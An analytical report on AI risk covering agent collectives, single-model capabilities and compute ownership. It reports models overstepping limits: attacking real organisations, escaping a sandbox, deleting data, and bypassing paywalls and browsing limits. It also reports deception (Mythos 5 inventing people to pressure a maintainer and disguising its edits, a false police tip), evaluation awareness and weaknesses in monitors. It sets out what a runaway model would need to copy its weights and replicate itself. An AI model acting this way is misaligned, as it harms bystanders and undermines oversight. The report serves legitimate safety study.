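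In one example, four AI agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A divides up the work, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D writes code to analyse them, and A combines the results. Companies have good reason to work this way because a cheap specialist agent is often good enough, and common standards for messages between agents make it easy to add one. As more agents join, the network can complete a wider range of tasks, and people might not notice when it becomes general. Its abilities could also jump suddenly if somebody introduced a much better coordinator.

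Puelma Touzel (2026) models such a jump mathematically in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*. Agents in the model meet in pairs, and each must go first or give way. They earn an average of 4 points each if they take opposite roles and 2.5 if they choose without a coordinating signal. Lasting roles appear once the product of four quantities exceeds 1: how long an agent's reputation lasts, how well agents use what they observe, how clearly they can see one another's reputations, and how strong the shared rules are. If the product is 0.7, raising each quantity by 10% brings it to about 1.02, so four minor improvements to a platform could together change the behaviour of everything on it.

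Depending on the rules, roles in the model emerge either one after another or in an avalanche without visible warning. The platform's operator could still predict which pattern will occur by measuring how agents' reputations vary together before the threshold. The model covers only agents learning to take turns in a simple game, which is far from general intelligence.

How seriously to take this route depends on whether groups are more capable than the best single model. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that diverse groups are, at least for major discoveries, because they search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive, and can let some members be careful while others take risks. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept working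 on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that a group of specialists can need far less data than a single general learner. When a problem depends on D independent quantities, the general learner's error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the amount of training data. With D = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as much data. If the problem splits into parts that depend on only 5 quantities each, specialists need 32 times as much. But the calculation assumes that tasks almost always reach the right specialist, and that the single model learns none of the problem's structure on its own. Real models learn a great deal of it, so their disadvantage must be much smaller.

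*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reviews earlier work on groups of agents and reports mixed results. Many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But one agent often does as well as a team of identical agents, and a study of 260 set-ups found that coordination reduced accuracy on tasks with steps that must be done in order.

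Even if groups do win, one developer can own and direct the whole group, as OpenAI did in this case. Tomašev and colleagues say the agents may be copies of one model and that a single coordinator could talk to all of them. Copies that pursue the same goals count as one system, so the one-system argument covers a group like this. A patchwork is a separate danger only if its members have different owners or different goals. It would then be harder to stop, since no single company could switch all of it off.

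Tomašev and colleagues would keep agents in a controlled marketplace with monitored connections to the outside world. Every agent would have a registered legal owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or pause trading if activity surged. Overseers would watch for stable, tightly connected clusters of agents, which might be the core of a new collective intelligence. But agents are useful because they act in the real world, and every connection that makes them more useful weakens the barrier around the marketplace. Companies already run agents on the open internet and would need a strong reason to move them.

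### Experiments with teams of agents

Two recent studies show how a group can do worse than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average. The AI therefore had to decide how far to put safety before money.

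The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. They tried five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's programs than for the lone agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and about 5 or less for the two weaker models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

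Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers worked on their own parts and were less likely than a lone agent to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, the lone agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. This finding warrants some caution because another Claude model identified the behaviours and knew how each run had ended, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

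Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a lone agent.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models. The agents in the teams could send one another messages. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

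| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. The message containing the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. With the shared computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5's agents that did anything also fell as teams grew, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

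Simple fixes often worked, but each setting needed a different one. Better instructions to the clinic's agents raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent. In the fourth setting, blocking an agent's orders until it had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

These experiments show that a group can do harm even when no member has a harmful goal. They can't be used to estimate how much harm a society of agents would do. Real societies should be better at correcting errors than a simulated clinic, because they have regulators, courts and newspapers, and their members learn from past mistakes. But the researchers could see the whole problem and quickly appoint a leader, whereas nobody can appoint one for the world economy. The results are most informative about places that resemble the simulations, such as a company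 where agents share budgets and code.

The surest way to avoid these coordination failures may be to let one agent act for everyone, but an agent that managed budgets for many companies and calendars for many hospitals would be much closer to the kind of single system that could take over.

### Which safety tests miss these dangers?

Developers mostly test one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues note that the usual safety methods, such as training on human ratings and monitoring a model's written reasoning, assume a single powerful AI. Such tests are still necessary, since a model that is dangerous alone will probably be dangerous in a group. But a model can pass all of them and still contribute to any of these failures:

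| Test of one model | What it misses | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model makes mistakes or falls for an attack | Whether other models fail on the same inputs | Giving many companies' models the same inputs and comparing their failures |
| Whether it can perform dangerous tasks | What it can do with other agents' skills and tools | Testing the most capable groups and monitoring networks of agents |
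| Whether it notices and prevents harm when working alone | Whether it leaves the problem to others in a team | Repeating the test with the team that a customer will really use |
| Whether it follows its user's instructions | Whether people can still overrule the institutions that use it | Tracking which decisions AI makes and whether people can reverse them |

Srinivasan and colleagues' results show why the third test is necessary. The same model had the largest gap between team and lone-agent performance on one task and the smallest on another, so neither its score when working alone nor its teamwork on a different task would have predicted the gap.

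A developer can test teams of its own models, but comparing failures across companies requires access to all their models, which a government institute is more likely to get than a competitor. No laboratory test can detect the gradual loss of human influence, because every model involved may be doing exactly what its user asked.

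## How much harm can a single system do today?

Testing one model at a time misses the dangers of models acting in groups, but it is the best way to measure what a single system can do. A lone system attempting something on the scale of a takeover would have to break into computers, obtain money and chips, persuade people, do research, and carry out long plans before anyone stopped it. The best models of 2026 can do some of this well and some of it badly. Several have also used these abilities on real organisations without permission.

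### The abilities a lone system would need

Hacking is the most advanced of these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures it on simulated computer networks. One test is a 32-step break-in at a simulated company, which takes human experts about 20 hours. gentic.news reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the break-in in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic has since built stronger models. However, a real company may have security staff who notice an intruder before the attack is complete.

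The ability to earn money has grown fastest. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A system working for itself would also have to find clients, keep them despite failing more than half the time, and collect the money without revealing that it was an AI.

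Research ability is harder to judge, because people still choose most of the problems and check the answers. AI already does a good part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, but no model that Epoch AI tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. That is long enough to rob a company, but a longer plan, such as secretly building up a large stock of chips, would probably take months.

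The best evidence on persuasion comes from an attempt that failed, in a test that AISI ran in July 2026.

### The attack on a software project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

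In the worst run, the instructions given to Mythos 5 mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The model first tried allowed methods. When those failed, it submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the test, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

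An outside developer ran some of the model's code in a protected environment and warned the maintainers, who did not accept the submission. The model kept pressing them until it ran out of tokens. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. It also said the mistaken instructions did not fully explain the behavior, since agents had acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

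One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and it was a crude form of the cooperation that would turn many copies into one system.

Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, in earlier incidents or in its own tests. It judged the case about as serious as the worst of the four incidents it had assessed in September. The model strayed somewhat less far from its task, because it began with permitted methods, but it was more dishonest. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the attack at once.

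### Would it have stopped if it had known?

Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by resuming the run just before the model submitted its code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

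With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In Anthropic's own replays, which Bot Mutiny summarises, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from early points in the run. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the record made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum". AISI added facts in its replays, while Anthropic edited the model's reasoning, but both sets of results suggest that a warning is of little use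 once an attack has begun.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was probably "motivated", meaning biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

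This bias can mislead monitors as well. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the worst of the September cases, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

To find out whether other models would do the same, AISI put eight of them through 100 simulated hacking challenges:

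| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much safer here, but they also raised the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

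OpenAI's models show the opposite trend, which AISI had noticed before GPT-6 Astra's release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The 32% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, far above their rates of 1% or less in AISI's challenges. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

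### Other harm to real organisations

The attack on the software project failed, but others succeeded. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, it had told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
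- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. In most replays, it carried on.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside organisations after it had been unable to abort its task.

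In an incident that took more skill, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

All these models were doing hacking exercises, so their instructions already told them to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour, some of it during everyday work at the company. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local governments.

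In one case covered by Bot Mutiny, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. In another, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect Georgia vote totals for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to and it did not reach any individual voter's records. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and says it notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

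People were often slow to notice, so a harmful system may not need to be good at hiding if nobody is looking. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". It didn't discover January's Opus 4.6 incident until August, because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. AISI's staff were much quicker. They spotted unusual data leaving a test machine about three days after the unauthorised actions began, and stopped every run within an hour.

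### What would a runaway model need?

AISI could stop the agents so quickly because somebody else controlled the chips they ran on. An agent can send commands to computers all over the world, but the model that produces them stays in its developer's data centre, so ending the run ends the attack. A model would escape this control only if a copy of its weights ran on hardware that its developer could not switch off.

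If a leading model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Copying them over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours, but an H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 13 chips. A realistic minimum would be two standard servers with eight chips each, which together draw up to about 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 average American homes. Hacked laptops would be a poor substitute because the parts of the model have to exchange data for every token, and home internet connections are far too slow for that.

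At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. If a finished freelance job paid $200, the system would need to complete about six jobs a day to cover the rent, which would take 14 attempts at Fable 5.2's success rate. Under the assumptions used to estimate that OpenAI could run 17 million copies, 16 chips could run about 160, which would be plenty for this work, if their conversations were short enough to fit in the remaining memory. Finding clients and a chip supplier who asked no questions would be much harder than supplying the labour.

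In theory, a small runaway system could therefore cover its own costs, and 160 tireless hackers could do a lot of damage. But it would be tiny compared with a large AI company. Renting enough chips to run 17 million copies would cost about $125 million a day, if any provider had that many available, and the provider would want to know who the customer was.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested models on the separate steps of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, starting them on new machines and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. It could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends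 Report* (December 2025), two newer models scored above 60% on the institute's self-replication tests, though AISI considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed.

These scores probably understate what today's models can do. In one of the September incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment accounts to buy one. It failed to get the money but found a free way to register. Identity checks of that kind are only a small obstacle, and a company renting out 16 expensive chips can ask for much more, such as a passport, a bank account or a signed contract.

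Two routes avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, though the best ones trail the leading closed models by some months. A misaligned model might also stay where it is and secretly use its developer's chips for its own purposes. It wouldn't need money or a provider to rent it chips, and the main obstacle would be the developer's monitoring.

### How far is this from a takeover?

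A single AI system can already do real harm to people who have nothing to do with it, against its developer's wishes. No system has come close to taking over. The attacks hit a few organisations at a time, and none of the models is known to have copied itself, kept lasting control of chips or money, or resisted when people stopped it.

The evidence has changed considerably since 2023, when Hadshar, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public examples of misaligned AI seeking power. Mythos 5 has since sought money, accounts and access to other people's machines. Anthropic stresses that the model did so only to complete its exercise, and found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four September incidents. This is reassuring about the models' goals, but only partly reassuring about their possible behavior, since even an innocent goal can lead a system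 to seek resources.

Researchers who worry about later models often consider today's models fairly safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, rates current models as low-risk but puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). These views are consistent if ability grows faster than alignment improves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. For example, a model that misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but did five times as much damage each time would be two and a half times as dangerous.

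In AISI's simulations, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. More capable models like these could therefore attack more often, even if they were no more willing to do harm. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly held back on the grounds that an attack was harmful or out of bounds, which is a much better sign if they behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

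How much harm a single system can do is becoming harder to check. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema reports that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's behaviour audits. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or whether it makes the model look safer than it is.

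## Who owns the world's AI computing power, and who uses it?

A runaway AI system might struggle to rent 16 chips, but a few companies already have millions. Which companies these are depends on whether we count owners or users. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. It belongs to SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user because Anthropic rents the whole site. A data centre's owner decides who may rent it and can cut off a tenant, while the user decides which models its chips train and run.

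### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A short Epoch AI post gives looser figures, "about two-thirds" and "~60%", but 71% and 63% are more reliable because they come with the underlying calculation.

Google is by far the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits it with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Meta owned about 2.3 million. If the world's total was 20 million, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million.

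Epoch AI makes these estimates by working out how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then dividing them among the buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. It gives each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median result. The hardest part is estimating how many Nvidia and AMD chips each company bought.

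The method has several weak points. It counts a chip when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before the chip is running. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and puts many others in a category called "Other". Some data centres also have several owners. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta holds only 20% of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings. These problems probably don't change the overall picture, because the five companies would own less than half of the total only if the estimate had credited them with over 4 million H100-equivalents that belong to others.

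### The users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, a rough estimate of how much compute was running at the time:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
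| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Use is much less concentrated than ownership. The largest user had about 11% of the running compute, while the largest owner had about a quarter of all the chips sold. OpenAI and Anthropic rank higher as users than as owners because they own very few chips. The estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's use overlap so much that either could have been the largest user.

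Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If the delay were six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used 51%. The shorter delay is more plausible, because the cloud company CoreWeave said its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025.

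The estimates for individual developers vary in quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

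The figure for Anthropic is less certain, because it depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic rented cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

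For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the difficulty is how their parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought this took about half of Meta's AI compute, though the company has since given more priority to its most advanced models.

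The compute that the five developers don't use probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Companies that own chips, unlike those that rent them, could quickly redirect some of this compute to their own AI labs. If Google gave DeepMind all of its chips, DeepMind would have about three times as much compute as it had at the end of 2025. This is unlikely in normal times because Google would lose its cloud income and have to break contracts with customers, including Anthropic.

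### How quickly could two developers take most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the running compute at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* includes a simple illustration of how this share could grow. Suppose that two developers begin with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is:

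20% × (4/3)^t

It grows by a third each year, so it doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates:

| Yearly growth of the two developers | Yearly growth of the world's total | Time for their share to double | Their share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 47% |
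| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 82% |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 years | 35% |
| 3 times | 3 times | Never | 20% |

The newest data fits the middle two rows best. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total will eventually grow at about the same rate.

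Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year.

Growth like this has to slow once the two developers have most of the chips, because they can then grow only as fast as factories make new ones. For them to keep quadrupling, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* says this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

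### Why so few companies own the chips

The main reason is cost. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, mostly in data centres and their equipment. Fitzgerald lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's total also covers its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter.

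Few other companies make enough profit from their existing businesses to pay for investment on this scale, and it strains even these four. The cash they had left after investment in the year to September 2026 was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in.

The big owners of computing power have to keep buying more to maintain their share of the world's total. If the amount of computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's sales will make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A company with a quarter of the world's total that stopped buying would have only a tenth a year later. A newcomer with enough money could catch up with the big owners within a few years.

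Another advantage of size is that only very large buyers can recoup the cost of designing their own chips, which is much the same for a thousand chips as for a million. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic probably used more than half of them. These chips make Google and Amazon less dependent on Nvidia, which had sold about two-thirds of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025.

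Nvidia and its competitors themselves depend on a few suppliers for advanced memory, silicon wafers from the most modern factories, and packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous overview of the industry, estimates that the South Korean company SK Hynix makes around 60% of the advanced memory. It also identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These companies can't expand quickly, so a buyer can't get more chips at short notice just by offering more money.

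Shortages favour buyers who can commit early. By the end of September 2026, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases of equipment, energy and other needs. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic signed compute deals worth that amount in that time. Such contracts reserve capacity years ahead, so a developer that starts looking later may find little left. Even Microsoft has had trouble getting enough capacity. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

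Electricity may become the tightest limit. In March 2025, the largest AI supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects that the largest one in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if growth continues, more than any existing industrial site uses. Many companies no longer want to wait for the public grid. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) counts plans for 177 gigawatts of gas power built for data centres, enough for 65% of American homes. Companies may never build some of these plants, but the plans show that large data centres increasingly need their own power stations, which smaller companies would struggle to finance.

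### Landlords and tenants

AI developers and the companies that own their chips depend on each other, and many of them also compete. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds rival models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are all investors in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Google therefore earns money from Anthropic's success through both chip rentals and its investment, even when Anthropic takes customers from Gemini.

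Some companies that own AI chips also rent them from others. Meta rents chips from Google, Google rents them from SpaceX, and Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. One chip may have an owner, a middleman and a user, and each has some say over what happens to it.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of the newer Colossus 2, which shows how strong this dependence can become. SpaceX had had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

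*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms the two companies have filed with the US financial regulator. In June, the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By October, the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total over terms that run into 2029. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

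In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer paid SpaceX about $5 billion, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. If that is right, about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to SpaceX. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

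SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, and which company has the stronger bargaining position depends on how scarce chips are. SpaceX told the regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. If the rental ended, Anthropic would have only three months to replace a large part of its compute in a market where most capacity is already taken. In a glut, SpaceX would have expensive buildings to fill, and Anthropic could ask for a lower price.

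A developer can protect itself by renting from several owners. OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft but now also has contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Owning chips would give a developer more independence, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A developer that owns chips still needs somewhere to put them and enough electricity to run them.

### From public laboratories to private companies

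Governments and universities used to own a large share of the world's most powerful AI computers. Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The most powerful in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. By March 2025 it was Colossus 1, which was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit.

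The public sector kept building larger computers, but the performance of the leading company machines grew faster, at 2.7 times a year compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows about eightfold in six years.

The data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Companies' true share may well be higher than 80%, because Google says little about where it installs its TPUs and the data misses many of them. Governments can still use export rules and permits to influence who gets chips, but few could now train a leading model on their own machines.

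### The United States, China and everyone else

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and factory output to estimate that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

China's share depends a great deal on what one counts:

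| What is counted | China's share of the world's total |
|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
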